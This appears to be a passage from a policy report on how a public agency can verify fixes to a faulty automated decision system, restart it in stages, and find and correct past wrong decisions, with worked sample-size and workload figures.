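The agency should check that a wrong rule has been fixed by testing the system on the situations the rule got wrong, with answers worked out by hand. It needs a large enough sample to check that a raised error rate has fallen. Suppose it tests the corrected system on 1,000 past cases and allows a restart if it finds no more than 31 errors. A system with the normal 2% error rate would pass about 99% of the time, while one with a 4.5% error rate would pass only about 2% of the time. Checking 1,000 cases would take 20 people one day. A sample of 200 would be much less reliable, as one reviewer's monthly count was.

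The agency can then bring the system back into use in stages, starting with a small share of cases that staff check before the decisions take effect. Anthropic also restored access to its two models in stages, after training a filter to block the weakness the government had cited.

If an investigation finds no fault, the officer can end the pause without these tests. A short record of what staff checked would still help if another reviewer raised the same concern.

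### What happens to decisions already made?

The agency should first save the data, software version and output behind each decision, because an update or a shutdown could destroy the evidence. It should then pause the harmful effects of doubtful decisions while it checks them.

The search for wrong decisions must go back to when the fault began, which may be long before anyone noticed it. Suppose a faulty update ran for 20 working days and the system made 1,000 decisions a day. About 900 of the 20,000 decisions would be wrong, 500 because of the fault and 400 because of the system's ordinary errors. One person checking 50 cases a day would need 400 working days to check all 20,000 by hand.

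Running the old cases through the corrected system is faster. If the results differ in about 500 cases, one person could check them in ten working days. This method would miss most of the 400 ordinary errors, because the corrected system would probably repeat them. It also fails if the original data were wrong, as in Allegheny County's live database queries, unless the agency can obtain the correct data.

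The agency should correct the faulty decisions it finds without waiting for people to appeal. Many will not know that a fault affected them, and some will no longer have the documents to prove it. In the Dutch benefits affair, demands for evidence delayed compensation even after officials had accepted that parents deserved it. An agency that already holds the correct information has little reason to ask people for it again.

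Some mistakes will have been in people's favour. A person who was overpaid because of a software fault may have had no way of knowing, and recovering the money could cause as much hardship as wrongly refusing it. The law may require repayment in some cases, but where the agency has a choice, it can correct future payments without recovering past overpayments.
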